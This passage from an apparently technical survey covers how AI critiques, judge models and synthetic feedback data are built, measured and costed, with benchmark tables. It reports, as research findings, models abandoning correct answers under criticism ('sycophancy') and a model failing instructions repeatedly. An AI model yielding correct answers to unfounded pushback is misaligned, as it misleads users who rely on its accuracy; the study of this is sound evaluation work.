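*Text2Grad* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used no rewritten answers. GPT-4o criticised model-written answers and marked the phrases it praised or faulted. A smaller model learned to produce similar critiques and marks, then supplied the reward for reinforcement learning. Tokens in praised phrases received 1, those in faulted phrases −1 and the rest 0, so the answering model learned which parts of its answer to change.

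Text2Grad used the Reddit posts that Scheurer and colleagues had collected as one of its datasets. Its summaries scored 0.291 on ROUGE-L, which measures overlap with human-written summaries on a scale from 0 to 1. Reinforcement learning with a single score per summary reached 0.262, and Scheurer and colleagues' method of learning from refinements reached 0.259.

Text2Grad averaged 66.1 percent on programming tests, compared with 62.5 percent for a single score. The average fell to 59.2 percent when GPT-4o marked phrases without first reasoning and writing a critique, so the extra text clearly improved the labels in this case. On the summaries, labelling about 70 percent of the tokens instead of 30 percent lowered the score to 0.196, mainly because many of the extra labels fell on words with little meaning of their own.

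### What one example costs

The price of a synthetic example depends on how many tokens the models read and write. Suppose a prompt has 400 tokens, the answer 500, the critique 400, the refinement 500 and the judge's verdict 100. Each step has to read the relevant text from the earlier ones:

| Step | Input tokens | Output tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Answer | 400 | 500 |
| Critique | 900 | 400 |
| Refinement | 1,300 | 500 |
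| One judgement | 1,400 | 100 |
| **Total** | **4,000** | **1,500** |

Banerjee and colleagues used prices of $0.29 per million input tokens and $0.59 per million output tokens, which one provider charged in July 2026 for Qwen3-32B, an open model. At those prices, one attempt costs

4,000 × $0.29 ÷ 1,000,000 + 1,500 × $0.59 ÷ 1,000,000 = $0.002

If a quarter of the attempts pass the filter, each kept example costs about $0.008, or $82 for 10,000. The token counts and acceptance rate are invented, and the cost is sensitive to them. A reasoning model that writes ten times as many tokens would raise the cost per kept example to about $0.04. On hard problems, where perhaps one attempt in a hundred succeeds, each kept example would cost $0.20 even with the original token counts.

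Using 32 judgements instead of one, as Banerjee and colleagues did, raises the price of a kept example from $0.008 to about $0.066. For their helpfulness data, the judge generated 55 times as many tokens as the model that produced the data.

### What "fully synthetic" can conceal

A stronger teacher model is the easiest input to overlook, because the text it produces is also synthetic. CriticGen needed three commercial models. At a hypothetical $0.01 per call, calling each model once per example would cost about $36,000 for the 1.2 million examples, not counting those the filters rejected. A leading laboratory trying to improve its best model may have no stronger teacher available.

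A verifier can replace the teacher, but someone has to supply the answers or tests. SCoRe and self-critique fine-tuning both used public collections of problems, which cost the researchers nothing. A company that wants to train a model to review insurance claims would first need a collection of claims with reliable decisions, and if none existed, it would have to pay specialists to create one.

Human preference labels can also be used to filter synthetic critiques. Yu, Chen and colleagues (2024) developed one such method, Critic-RM, in *Self-Generated Critiques Boost Reward Modeling for Language Models*. For each pair of answers, a model writes several critiques of each answer and gives a score with each critique. The researchers keep only the critiques whose scores agree with people's preference between the two answers. They then train a reward model to write critiques and use them when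 it scores answers.

Critic-RM was 3.7 to 7.3 percent more accurate than ordinary reward models and judge models. It requires no stronger teacher model and no more human labels than an ordinary reward model. The critiques are therefore a cheap addition for a developer who already owns the labels. A developer who has to buy labels, at a hypothetical price of $1 per comparison, would pay over 100 times as much for each label as for a $0.008 critique.

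The model that generates synthetic data may itself have been trained on human feedback. Constitutional AI replaced human judgements of harm, but it started with an assistant trained on human judgements of helpfulness. Bai and colleagues also used 42,496 human-written harmful prompts and 135,296 human comparisons of helpfulness. They collected another 18,409 human comparisons to test the finished models. A developer who rents a modern assistant by the token benefits from such work without seeing its cost.

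The methods in this section combine these inputs in different ways:

| Method | What models write | What people or other models supply |
|---|---|---|
| Constitutional AI | Critiques, rewrites and judgements of harm | Principles, many of the prompts, and human feedback on helpfulness |
| RISE, self-taught version | Failed and better attempts | Known answers |
| SCoRe | Both attempts | Known answers or unit tests |
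| Critic-RM | Critiques and scores | Human preference labels |
| Self-critique fine-tuning | Solutions and critiques | Known answers, and GPT-4o's scores in the later stage |
| Text2Grad, for summaries | Critiques and marked phrases | GPT-4o, and human-written summaries for the initial fine-tuning |
| CriticGen | Criteria, scores, critiques and rewrites | GPT-5, Claude and Gemini |

### Errors that pass the filter

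A filter removes a bad example only if the judge detects the error. When the generator and the judge are the same model, or were trained on similar data, they may make the same mistakes. For example, a model might have learned incorrectly that a library function returns results in order. It writes a program that relies on this, then approves the program as the judge. Running the program could expose the mistake, but having the model judge it again probably would not.

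The mathematics results from Madaan and colleagues show how serious this can be. ChatGPT got 25.2 percent of the problems wrong on its first attempt, but its feedback was "everything looks good" in 94 percent of cases. Even if every solution it criticised was wrong, it must have approved at least three quarters of the wrong ones. A developer who kept only the approved solutions would have reduced the error rate from 25 percent to no less than 20 percent. When an outside source told the model that its answer was wrong, self-refinement raised accuracy by more than five points. ChatGPT has improved greatly since 2023, but the problem can recur wherever a model makes mistakes it can't recognise.

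Taking more votes from the same judge can make a wrong answer more likely to be approved. If a judge approves a particular wrong answer 80 percent of the time, a single vote rejects it one time in five, but a majority of 32 votes almost never does. Banerjee and colleagues report that their judge's individual votes matched its majority verdict 92 percent of the time on helpfulness and 88 percent on summaries. They point out that this consistency doesn't show that people would agree with the verdict.

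Judges from different companies, as in CriticGen, are more likely to catch one another's mistakes, but they can still share some. Du and colleagues acknowledge that their model may inherit biases and blind spots from its training data. Known answers and unit tests depend less on the models, although a solution can reach the right answer through faulty reasoning and a faulty program can pass incomplete tests.

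The remaining option is to have people check a sample. At three minutes per example and $40 an hour, checking 200 examples costs $400, as much as generating about 49,000 kept examples at $0.008 each. If 20 percent of the dataset is wrong, the error rate in a random sample of that size would usually be within six percentage points of the true rate.

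## How the quality of a critique is measured

Counting the bad critiques in a sample requires a definition of a bad critique. Accuracy alone is not enough to define one, because an accurate critique can be too trivial to matter and a mistaken one can still lead the answering model to find a real fault.

### Four properties of a good critique

A good critique has four properties:

- It is true.
- It covers the serious faults.
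- The answering model can act on it.
- The answer improves afterward.

A critique can have one of these qualities and lack another. Suppose a program is meant to average a list of prices, but it divides the total by one less than the number of prices. Its variable names are also unclear.

| Critique | True | Covers the serious fault | Can be acted on | Answer improves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The variable names are unclear." | Yes | No | Yes | Slightly, but the average is still wrong |
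| "The average comes out too high." | Yes | Yes | Barely | Only if the model finds the cause |
| "Divide by the number of prices, not by one less." | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the model follows it |
| "The loop skips the last price." | No | No | Yes | Perhaps, if the model notices the real fault while checking |

Improvement depends on the model that rewrites the answer as well as on the critique, so measuring it tests two models at once.

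### Ratings and known faults

The most direct way to measure a critique's quality is to ask people how helpful it is. Raters use scales differently, so one person's 5 out of 7 may be another's 3. McAleese and colleagues therefore had each contractor score four critiques of the same program side by side, then counted which critique in each pair scored higher. They summarised the results as Elo scores, which apply the Bradley–Terry formula on the scale used in chess. A critic that leads by 100 points should win 64 percent of comparisons. The scores are relative, so a critic can rank first even if all the critiques are poor.

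A helpfulness rating also mixes accuracy and coverage with style. A more specific measure is whether a critique mentions a fault that somebody has planted or already found. For some tasks, a program can check this. Saunders and colleagues had models add six-digit numbers and criticise the sums. If a model answers 505,579 + 900,050 with 1,505,629, a valid critique has to identify the wrong digit (the first 5) and give its correct value (4).

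A critique can catch a known fault and still be wrong about everything else. For example, a list of 20 complaints might include the planted bug and 19 faults that don't exist. Raters therefore also need to record invented faults and trivial complaints, as McAleese and colleagues' contractors did.

### Precision, recall and length

Two measures from information retrieval describe this problem:

Precision = correct claims in the critique ÷ all claims in the critique

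Recall = serious faults the critique mentions ÷ all serious faults in the answer

Suppose a program has five serious faults, and a critic lists possible problems in order of confidence. The numbers are invented, and each correct comment identifies a different fault:

| Comments | Correct comments | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 100% | 40% | 57% |
| 5 | 4 | 80% | 80% | 80% |
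| 10 | 5 | 50% | 100% | 67% |

F1 combines precision and recall as 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), and is low if either one is low. An extra comment can never reduce recall, but it usually reduces precision once a critic has listed the obvious faults, because it is then less likely to be correct than the average earlier comment. McAleese and colleagues found that critiques with more claims caught more bugs but also had more invented and trivial ones, and that the models that invented bugs most often were also more likely to catch real ones.

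Sun, Li and colleagues (2024), in *The Critique of Critique*, automated both measures. GPT-4 writes a reference answer and a reference critique, then splits the reference critique and the critique under test into single claims. It checks each claim in the tested critique for accuracy, and checks whether that critique covers each claim in the reference. The average results for three sources of critiques were:

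| Source | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| People | 83.2% | 60.7% |
| GPT-3.5 | 80.8% | 64.3% |
| Auto-J, an open critic model with 13 billion parameters | 76.4% | 70.7% |

In a sample of 100 answers, human critiques contained 3.3 claims on average and model-written ones 8.1, so the human critiques were more accurate but less complete. The comparison may underrate the human critiques, because recall gave them no credit for real faults that GPT-4 had missed.

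The method also gives every claim equal weight, so a correct complaint about spelling raises precision as much as a correct report of a security hole. Sun and colleagues consider recall unsuitable for creative writing because nobody can list every good suggestion. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) uses human critiques as the reference for both precision and recall. Precision then measures agreement with those critiques, so a correct point that the human critics missed counts as an error.

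### CriticEval's four dimensions

Lan, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *CriticEval*, tested 35 models on nine kinds of task, including translation, summaries, chat, mathematics and programming. They treated critique as four separate skills:

| Dimension | What the model does | Measure | GPT-4 Turbo | GPT-3.5 Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feedback | Criticises and scores one answer | Correlation with human scores (× 100) | 63.5 | 51.4 |
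| Comparison | Says which of two answers is better, and why | Percentage correct | 57.3 | 40.7 |
| Correction | Rewrites an answer after reading a critique | Percentage passing, for mathematics and code | 69.7 | 64.0 |
| Judging other feedback | Scores another model's critique | Correlation with human scores (× 100) | 62.9 | 28.7 |

GPT-3.5 Turbo was almost as good as GPT-4 Turbo at rewriting with the help of a critique, but much worse at judging one. Although both models are several years old, the gap shows why a test of rewriting can't replace a test of judgement.

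These measures cover scores, choices and rewrites. GPT-4 graded the text of a critique from 1 to 10 by comparing it with a reference critique that people had checked. The reference counted as an 8.

A critic's results also depend on the answers it criticises. Only 9 percent of the errors in low-quality answers were subtle, compared with 48 percent in high-quality ones. The models' critiques most often failed because they missed errors or gave no useful suggestion for fixing them. A critic that does well on a weak model's output may therefore miss much more in a strong model's output.

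### Weaknesses of judge models

Judge models often favour an answer because of where it appears in the prompt. To control for this, Lan and colleagues showed each pair of answers in both orders and counted a comparison as correct only if the model chose the better answer both times. A model that always picked the first answer would score zero, and one that guessed at random would score 25 percent. Qwen-7B-Chat, a small open model, scored 5.3 percent, which suggests that position often decided its choice.

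Judges also tend to prefer longer text, which is a particular problem for critiques because a long list of faults can look thorough even if many of them are false. Giving the judge a concise reference critique seems to help. With one, GPT-4 showed no sign of giving longer critiques higher marks, and the correlation between its marks and human ratings was 0.66, compared with 0.47 without a reference. The average for people was 0.79.

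A fixed penalty for length could remove useful detail. In *Learning the Loop, Not Just the Page* (2026), which trains models to build and repair web pages, revised pages scored 38.5 on average after the shortest critiques and 54.0 after the longest. The pattern was weaker or irregular for critics trained in other ways. Nobody controlled the length of the critiques, so these results don't show that longer critiques caused the higher scores.

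Another remedy is to have the judge check one claim at a time. Sun and colleagues found that when GPT-4 gave each model-written critique a single mark from 1 to 7, the marks had a correlation of only 0.39 with the human results. The F1 scores from their claim-by-claim method had a correlation of 0.89. The test favoured their method, though, because they calculated the human results with the same formula from people's verdicts on the same claims.

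Reference critiques do not remove biases that they share with the judge. GPT-4 Turbo drafted CriticEval's reference critiques, and people changed about a quarter of its feedback drafts. GPT-4 Turbo's own critiques then scored 7.84, close to the 8 assigned to the references. It may have deserved that score, but the test was unlikely to expose faults that both GPT-4 and the human reviewers had missed.

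### Right answers before and after a critique

Some tests check only whether the critic correctly judges an answer right or wrong, which avoids having to grade the text of the critique. In *RealCritic*, Tang, Li and colleagues (2025) had people examine critiques from one such test. The verdict was correct in 81.3 percent of cases, but 26 percent of all critiques were poor despite having a correct verdict. Of the critiques with a wrong verdict, 78 percent were good, compared with 68 percent of those with a correct one.

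Tang and colleagues judged critiques by whether the corrected answer was right. They gave models solutions to mathematics and multiple-choice questions, about half of them correct, so a model that approved everything would score about 50 percent. GPT-4o scored 55.1 percent and o1-mini, an early reasoning model, scored 65.6 percent.

A single accuracy figure still hides how many right answers the model abandoned. Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *ReCrit*, separate four outcomes. They call a change from wrong to right "correction" and a change from right to wrong "sycophancy". An answer that stays right counts as "robustness", and one that stays wrong as "boundary", because the question may be beyond the model's ability. Here is an invented example with 100 answers:

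| | Right after the critique | Wrong after the critique | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Right before** | 53 | 7 spoiled | 60 |
| **Wrong before** | 12 corrected | 28 | 40 |
| **Total** | 65 | 35 | 100 |

If a critic corrects 12 wrong answers and spoils 7 right ones, the net gain is 12 − 7 = 5. A critic that corrected 5 and spoiled none would have the same net gain, but users would never see a right answer replaced by a wrong one.

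The table also shows when a critic will start to do harm. If a is the share of answers that are right at first, c the share of wrong answers corrected, and s the share of right answers spoiled, then

net gain = (1 − a) × c − a × s

In the example, c is 12 ÷ 40 = 30 percent and s is 7 ÷ 60 = 11.7 percent. The gain falls to zero when a = c ÷ (c + s), or 72 percent. If the same rates held for a model that was right 80 percent of the time, the critic would correct 6 answers out of every 100 and spoil about 9.

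Xu and colleagues' feedback challenged the answer, asked the model to check it, or expressed approval, but contained no facts about the question. The experiment therefore tested how the answering model responds to criticism, not how good the criticism was. On a set of biology questions, the accuracy of Alibaba's large model Qwen3-Max fell from 51.2 to 48.8 percent. The percentages imply 172 questions, with 8 wrong answers corrected and 12 correct answers made wrong, a difference that could easily be chance.

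They also trained small models with different rewards for the four outcomes: 1 for a correction, 0.6 for keeping a right answer, −0.1 for remaining wrong and −1 for abandoning a right answer. These are the averages for a 9-billion-parameter model on three science tests:

| Training | Corrected | Spoiled | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.8% | 2.7% | 0.1 points |
| Reward for the final answer only | 3.9% | 3.7% | 0.2 points |
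| Separate rewards, with extra weight on the second answer | 8.1% | 1.7% | 6.4 points |

Rewarding only the final answer made the model change its mind more often in both directions, and the two effects almost cancelled out.

When answers are scored rather than judged right or wrong, evaluators can sort them by whether they improved, stayed the same or got worse. Du and colleagues did this for several models besides their own. Mistral-7B improved 56.7 percent of answers but made 27.4 percent worse, so reporting only the improvements would have been misleading.

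### Repeated feedback and Seq@K

Users often criticise an answer several times before they accept it. *Seq@K* (Yen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) measures the share of tasks a model solves within K attempts when it receives feedback after each failure. The feedback can be a bare statement that the answer failed, details of the failed tests, or a critique written by a model. The paper compares this share with Pass@K, the share the model solves in K independent attempts. It tests 16 models on seven benchmarks.

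The two measures can rank models differently. On AdvancedIF, a test of following complicated instructions, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 came last when given five independent attempts, solving 50 percent of the tasks. When it received a verdict on each requirement after every failure, it solved all the tasks and tied for first place. Feedback narrowed the gap between the best and worst models from 33 points to 7 on this test, but widened it from 11 points to 52 on HumanEval Pro, a programming test.

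Across 26 combinations of model and benchmark, the improvement from extra independent attempts had almost no correlation with the improvement from feedback (−0.08, with a 95 percent interval from −0.47 to 0.31). The estimate is imprecise, but a developer can't assume that a model with a high Pass@K will use critiques well.

Yen and colleagues also had Claude Opus 5.5 label 842 revisions. It labelled 44 percent as addressing all the feedback, 34 percent as addressing some and 22 percent as addressing none. A second model agreed with 80 percent of the labels it checked. In programming, 48 percent of the revisions by Qwen3 Coder Flash were identical to the attempt that had just failed.

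In one conversation, GPT-5.2 acted as an adviser on side jobs, with instructions to decline other questions. A user asked whether AI makes painting irrelevant, and the model answered. It then received feedback that it should have declined. Each revision kept the argument about painting and changed only the side job it recommended, so the model failed the same requirement five times.

Revisions that addressed all the feedback often still failed because they broke requirements that the previous attempt had met. Replacing earlier attempts in the conversation with a summary also lowered success on HealthBench, a medical test, by 14.4 points.

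Unlike ReCrit's table, Seq@K does not measure whether criticism makes a model abandon a correct answer, because testing stops at the first correct answer, before the model receives any criticism of it. A product without a verifier would have no way to tell when to stop.

### Leaked answers and skilled rewriters

Measures based on the revised answer, like outcome rewards in training, can credit a critic for revealing the answer or for a correction that the answering model made on its own.

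Yen and colleagues' results show how much private information can matter. On questions that required specialist knowledge, they counted how many of the requirements missed at first the models met in a later attempt:

| Help given | Requirements repaired |
|---|---|
| None (independent attempts) | 36.5% |
| A statement that the answer failed | 34.4% |
| Critique by a model that had not seen the marking criteria | 36.8% |
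| Critique by a model that had seen them | 73.8% |

Critics without the criteria were no more useful than trying again. A critic would not have the criteria in ordinary use, so an evaluation that supplies them is a poor measure of the critic's usefulness. Even test results can reveal part of the solution. In 15 of the 100 programming tasks, the tests called a function that the prompt never named, so a model could learn the name only from the feedback. Yen and colleagues excluded these tasks from their main comparisons.

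Testers can remove leaked answers before the answering model reads the critique. *In-Place Feedback* (2025) describes masking any passage in a message that reveals the correct answer. *Investigating Learner-Aware Design of LLM-Generated Educational Feedback* (2026) left out feedback that gave away the answer, then repeated the analysis with it included. The best type of feedback was the same either way, but two of the differences between types were statistically significant only when that feedback was included.

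To separate the critic from the rewriter, testers can give the same rewriter critiques from different sources. Lan and colleagues did this with two models, and measured how many revised answers in mathematics and programming passed:

| Source of the critique | Rewritten by InternLM2-20B | Rewritten by Llama-2-70B |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-70B | 7.2% | 5.3% |
| InternLM2-20B | 10.3% | 12.5% |
| GPT-4 Turbo, checked by people | 50.5% | 42.3% |

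The three sources ranked in the same order with both rewriters, so the ranking doesn't depend on one model's skill. It may still depend on leaked information, because GPT-4 Turbo had access to the correct answers when it drafted its critiques, and the annotators removed only direct references to those answers.

The usual control is direct refinement, in which a model revises its answer without a critique. In CriticEval, models had an average pass rate of 14.4 percent with direct refinement and 13.0 percent after reading their own critiques, so those critiques did not help. Kim and colleagues used critiques written for a different answer as a control, to test whether a critique's content matters or whether any extra text would help as much.

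When one model both criticises and rewrites an answer, it can ignore the old answer and solve the problem again. Tang and colleagues wrote their instructions to discourage this and checked the outputs for it. In their tests, GPT-4o answered 58.6 percent of the questions correctly when it solved them from scratch, compared with 55.1 percent when it corrected other models' solutions.

Extra components in the system can cause the same confusion. The full version of ReCrit adds a separate model that reads the candidate answers, reasons briefly and chooses the final one. This raised the 9-billion-parameter model's net gain from 6.4 to 9.0 points, but also raised the share of spoiled answers from 1.7 to 4.6 percent. Neither change measures how well the trained model itself handles criticism.

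### What each measure costs

Most of the cost of measuring a critique's quality comes from human work. Lan and colleagues estimated that having people write CriticEval's 3,608 reference critiques from scratch, at $8 each, would have cost $28,864 and taken 1,350 hours, so they had GPT-4 write the drafts. Testers can reuse the finished references for every new critic.

The table below gives rough costs of testing one critique. Except in the last row, the model costs use the token prices and text lengths from the earlier synthetic-data example, so a stronger judge would cost more. The human cost assumes five minutes of work at $40 an hour.

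| Measure | Work required | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Human rating of helpfulness, or of invented and trivial faults | One person reads the answer and the critique | $3.33 |
| Detection of a planted fault | Somebody plants the fault once, then a person or model checks each critique | $3.33 or less than $0.001, plus the planting |
| Mark from a judge with a reference | One model call | $0.0006, plus about $8 once for a human-written reference |
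| Precision and recall, claim by claim | About 19 model calls | $0.01 |
| Revised answer, with a verifier | One rewrite with the critique and one without | $0.001, plus the verifier |
| Seq@3 on programming tasks | Up to three attempts at one task | $0.003 to $0.007 (measured) |

Yen and colleagues used ten programming tasks to choose among four models. On HumanEval Pro, choosing by Seq@3 cost $0.81 and choosing by Pass@5 cost $1.02. With feedback, the models chosen by Seq@3 solved 96.8 percent of new tasks within five attempts, compared with 70.8 percent for those chosen by Pass@5. Unit tests supplied the feedback, so the costs do not include a critic or a judge.

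The number of answers needed can matter more than the price of testing each one. For n answers, the standard error of the net gain is

√((share corrected + share spoiled − net gain²) ÷ n)

If revision corrects 12 of 100 answers and spoils 7, the gain is 5 points with a standard error of 4.3 points, so it could easily be chance. Testing 400 answers would reduce the standard error to 2.2 points. At the prices above, the 300 extra tests would cost about 30 cents with an existing verifier, or $1,000 if a person had to judge each result.

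## Whether trained critics still help as models grow larger

A critic that improves one model's answers may not help a stronger model, which makes fewer mistakes and has more correct answers that a bad critique could spoil. Larger models also make better critics, which may offset this, but the faults that remain in their answers tend to be subtler and harder for a critic to catch. Results from older models, such as the estimate that CriticGPT's training was worth 30 times the pretraining compute, therefore don't establish whether trained critics help newer ones.

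### Better critics and subtler faults

In 2022, Saunders and colleagues studied summaries written by five models. Because the models had different pretraining data, the researchers ranked them by how well each predicted the human-written examples after fine-tuning, rather than by number of parameters. Labellers judged fewer than 15 percent of the weakest model's summaries flawless, compared with more than 30 percent of the strongest model's. Even among summaries with faults that labellers could find, models had more trouble criticising those written by stronger models.

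When models criticised their own summaries, the stronger models wrote helpful critiques more often, even though their summaries were harder to criticise. The trend was less clear on artificial tasks such as addition and alphabetical sorting, and Saunders and colleagues saw no strong reason to think it was a general rule.

The labellers may also have overlooked faults in the better summaries. In a separate test on longer texts, they found something to criticise in 54 percent of the strongest model's summaries when working alone and in 78 percent when shown model-written critiques.

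Rewriting helped only the larger models, and critiques added to the benefit only when the model used the best of several. Small models did especially badly when they had to rewrite every answer after a critique. For large models, rewriting with the best critique worked about as well as writing eight new summaries and keeping the best, which takes roughly the same amount of compute.

More recent evidence suggests that subtler faults are a serious obstacle. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had 15 models judge one another's answers without seeing the correct ones. Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68 percent of the wrong mathematics answers from Llama-3.1-8B but only 17 percent of those from Qwen3-32B, a much stronger model. Every model sometimes got the problems in this comparison wrong, so the difference was not simply due to the stronger model failing only on harder problems.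 The study tested verdicts of right or wrong rather than written critiques, but the result is relevant to both because a critic has to notice a fault before it can explain it.

Weaker models often contradicted themselves or made other obvious mistakes. Stronger models were more likely to make one early mistake, such as overlooking a case, and then reason consistently from it. On problems of medium difficulty, judges that were better at solving the problems were also better at judging answers, but on hard problems this ability made little difference. When the answers came from strong models, GPT-4o was hardly more useful as a judge than Qwen2.5-7B, because both missed many of the errors.

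Checking helped weaker models more. On 181 fairly easy mathematics problems, Gemma2-27B was 10.3 points more accurate than Gemma2-9B. After GPT-4o filtered both models' answers, the lead fell to 2.5 points. A developer with a good model for judging answers might therefore save money by using a smaller model to produce them.

### Recognising a bad answer without explaining it

A model can rate an answer as flawed without being able to describe the flaw. To measure this, Saunders and colleagues had a model write two answers to the same question and compared two ways of choosing between them. In the first, the model scored how likely each answer was to contain a flaw, and they kept the answer with the lower score. In the second, the model criticised both answers, people judged how serious the valid criticisms were, and the researchers kept the answer with the less serious flaw.

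If a model's scores lead to better choices than its critiques do, the model has detected something the critiques leave out. The scores did better for summaries and the logic puzzles mentioned earlier, while the critiques did better for addition and reading comprehension. On summaries, the gap stayed about the same from the weakest model to the strongest, although the method slightly favoured critiques because people discarded the invalid ones.

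The extra information in the scores may not identify a particular fault. Saunders and colleagues suggest that a model might detect a careless labeller's writing style and predict a flaw without being able to locate it. A developer who only wants to pick the better answer can then use the score, which costs almost nothing to produce. A written critique is worth its higher cost only if somebody has to understand or repair the fault.

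### Human-trained critics on a 70-billion-parameter model

In the HelpSteer3 experiments, Wang and colleagues tested whether human critiques can still improve a strong general-purpose model. They used their human-written critiques and edits to train two copies of Llama 3.3 70B, one as a critic and one as an editor. They applied both to answers from Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B, then the strongest open model of its size on their tests. The critic wrote ten critiques of each answer. The researchers removed those that called the answer perfect and gave the editor up to three of the rest.

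When trained only to imitate human edits, the editor left about 30 percent of answers unchanged even when the critiques named clear faults, perhaps because most human edits keep most of the original text. The team therefore trained a reward model to prefer good edits to bad or missing ones, and used it for reinforcement learning. The editor then stopped copying answers unchanged.

Arena Hard, the most difficult of their tests, has 500 requests, more than half of them about programming. A GPT-4 model compares each answer with one from an older GPT-4. AlpacaEval has 805 simpler requests and corrects for the judge's preference for longer answers. The lengths below come from a third test, MT Bench:

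| System | Arena Hard (95% range) | AlpacaEval | Average length in characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron alone | 85.0 (83.5–86.5) | 57.6 | 2,200 |
| Nemotron criticises and edits its own answer | 84.6 (83.1–85.8) | 64.6 | 3,587 |
| Trained critic, Nemotron edits | 85.4 (83.8–86.8) | 66.2 | 2,321 |
| Trained editor, no critiques | 84.5 (83.1–85.9) | 67.4 | 2,534 |
| Trained critic and editor, no reinforcement learning | 86.4 (84.9–87.9) | 64.4 | 2,284 |
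| Trained critic and editor | 87.0 (85.5–88.7) | 62.8 | 2,614 |

On the hard requests, the human-trained system scored 2.0 points higher than Nemotron alone, while self-critique scored 0.4 lower. The ranges for Nemotron alone and the full system overlap, so it is uncertain whether the gain is real. If the two scores are independent, the gain has a standard error of about 1.1 points. The system's 2.4-point lead over self-critique is slightly more certain.

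On the easier requests, self-critique scored 1.8 points higher than the human-trained system, a difference no larger than its standard error. Every form of rewriting beat the original answers on this test. Developers may not need human critiques for simple requests.

Self-critique also lengthened the answers by 63 percent, compared with 19 percent for the trained system. Nemotron's critiques of its own answers were four to five times as long as the trained critic's and often included requests for more detail. The extra text did not raise the Arena Hard score, but a developer would pay to generate it and users would read more.

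The editor trained without critiques had no reinforcement learning, so comparing it with the version of the full system that also had none shows how much the critiques contribute. Critiques raised the Arena Hard score from 84.5 to 86.4 and lowered the AlpacaEval score from 67.4 to 64.4. Neither difference is conclusive, but the pattern makes sense, because an editor can improve a simple answer without advice but may need a critique to find the fault in an answer to a hard programming question.

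The benefit was much larger for models that started with lower Arena Hard scores:

| Answering model | Alone | With trained critic and editor | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 27B | 47.5 | 76.2 | 28.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 62.4 | 74.8 | 12.4 |
| Nemotron 70B | 85.0 | 87.0 | 2.0 |

Much of Gemma's gain may come from the editor, a larger model that could replace weak passages with its own text. But Llama 3.3 70B still gained 12.4 points, even though Wang and colleagues had trained the critic and editor from that same model. Nemotron's small gain suggests that the same human data becomes less valuable as the answering model improves.

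### Counting the computing

A system that criticises and rewrites an answer uses more computing than one that answers once, so a fair test lets the simpler system use the same amount. A common approximation for the computing a model needs is

2 × number of parameters × number of tokens read and written

*Refining Over Resampling* (2026) uses this kind of estimate to compare self-correction with independent sampling. The estimate includes the text the model reads and writes, plus the compute used by any reward model that chooses the final answer.

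In the earlier synthetic-data example, one answer involves reading 400 tokens and writing 500, or 900 in total. The critique adds 1,300 tokens and the refinement another 1,800, which brings the total to 4,000. If one model does everything, answering, critiquing and refining once uses as much computing as 4.4 independent answers. With an 8-billion-parameter critic and a 70-billion-parameter answering model, the figure is about 3.2. To justify the computing, refined answers have to be better than the best of three or four independent ones.

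Wang and colleagues tried to test whether a critic and editor improve on simply picking the best of several answers. When Nemotron wrote 16 answers to each Arena Hard request and a reward model picked one, the score rose from 85.0 to 88.5. They then added a larger version of the critic and editor. Nemotron wrote eight answers, the editor revised each one based on 16 useful critiques, and the same reward model picked the best revision, which raised the score to 91.0. The 2.5-point lead has a standard error of about 0.9, so it is unlikely to be chance.

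Wang and colleagues report that both methods generated about 16 times as many tokens as a single answer. That figure matches the eight answers and eight edits alone, so it appears to leave out the critiques. The critic had to write 64 critiques of each answer to get 16 useful ones. If the 64 were as long as the human critiques, which averaged 438 characters, they contained nearly 13 times as much text as an average MT Bench answer. With the critiques of all eight answers included, the system would have written about 120 times as much text as a single answer.

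The experiment therefore shows that the system beat the best of 16 answers, but not that it beat independent sampling with the same amount of compute. The researchers also used Arena Hard scores to choose which parts of the system to enlarge, which gave it another advantage. Replacing the reward model with a newer one raised the score to 92.7, but the researchers did not make the same upgrade for the 16 independent answers.

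A small human evaluation compared the enlarged system with Nemotron alone on 44 usable requests. People preferred the system's answer 16 times and Nemotron's 7 times, and rated the rest about the same. If the two were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur about 9 percent of the time.

### Teaching the improvements to one model

Running so many critiques for every request would be expensive, so Wang and colleagues also used the enlarged system to produce training data. They collected its best answers to about 22,000 prompts and fine-tuned three models on them. The finished models answer directly, without a critic or an editor. Their Arena Hard scores were:

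| Model | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 18.3 | 55.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 62.4 | 88.8 |
| Nemotron 70B | 85.0 | 88.4 |

Llama 3.3 70B gained 26.4 points from synthetic text, but the system that produced the text had learned from human critiques and edits. The method therefore still needs human data, though it lets a developer produce many more training examples from the same amount.

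The whole gain can't be attributed to the critiques, because the data began as answers from Nemotron, which scored 85.0 before any editing. Llama might have improved almost as much by imitating the unedited answers, but the experiment did not test this. Nemotron's own gain of 3.4 points is a better measure of what the system added, though it also reflects the reward model's choice among eight revisions. Choosing among 16 unedited answers alone raised Nemotron's score to 88.5.

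Training the critic and the editor took 149 hours on machines with eight H100 processors, or 1,192 GPU-hours. At an illustrative price of $2.50 per GPU-hour, this would cost about $3,000. Fine-tuning a 70-billion-parameter model on the results took only 128 GPU-hours, or $320. These figures exclude the human labour and the computing needed to generate the data. With eight answers per prompt and 64 critiques per answer, the critic would have written over 11 million critiques.

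### Self-correction without outside information

Most developers would prefer a model that finds its own mistakes without a trained critic, a verifier or human help. In 2023, Huang and colleagues argued in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* that models at the time generally could not do this on reasoning tasks. Asking a model to reconsider often made its answers worse, and some earlier successes had relied on the correct answer to decide when to stop revising.

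That conclusion no longer holds for every task. Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, tested five newer models, which had to revise their answers without any outside information. The logic problems below ask for true-or-false values that satisfy every condition in a formula. BBEH is a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, and Humanity's Last Exam consists of expert-level questions:

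| Test | DeepSeek V3.1 | Gemini Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Logic problems | 78.6% → 92.7% | 97.0% → 100% |
| BBEH, open-ended questions | 35.3% → 47.0% | 80.9% → 82.3% |
| Humanity's Last Exam, multiple choice | 13.5% → 20.0% | 34.2% → 35.4% |

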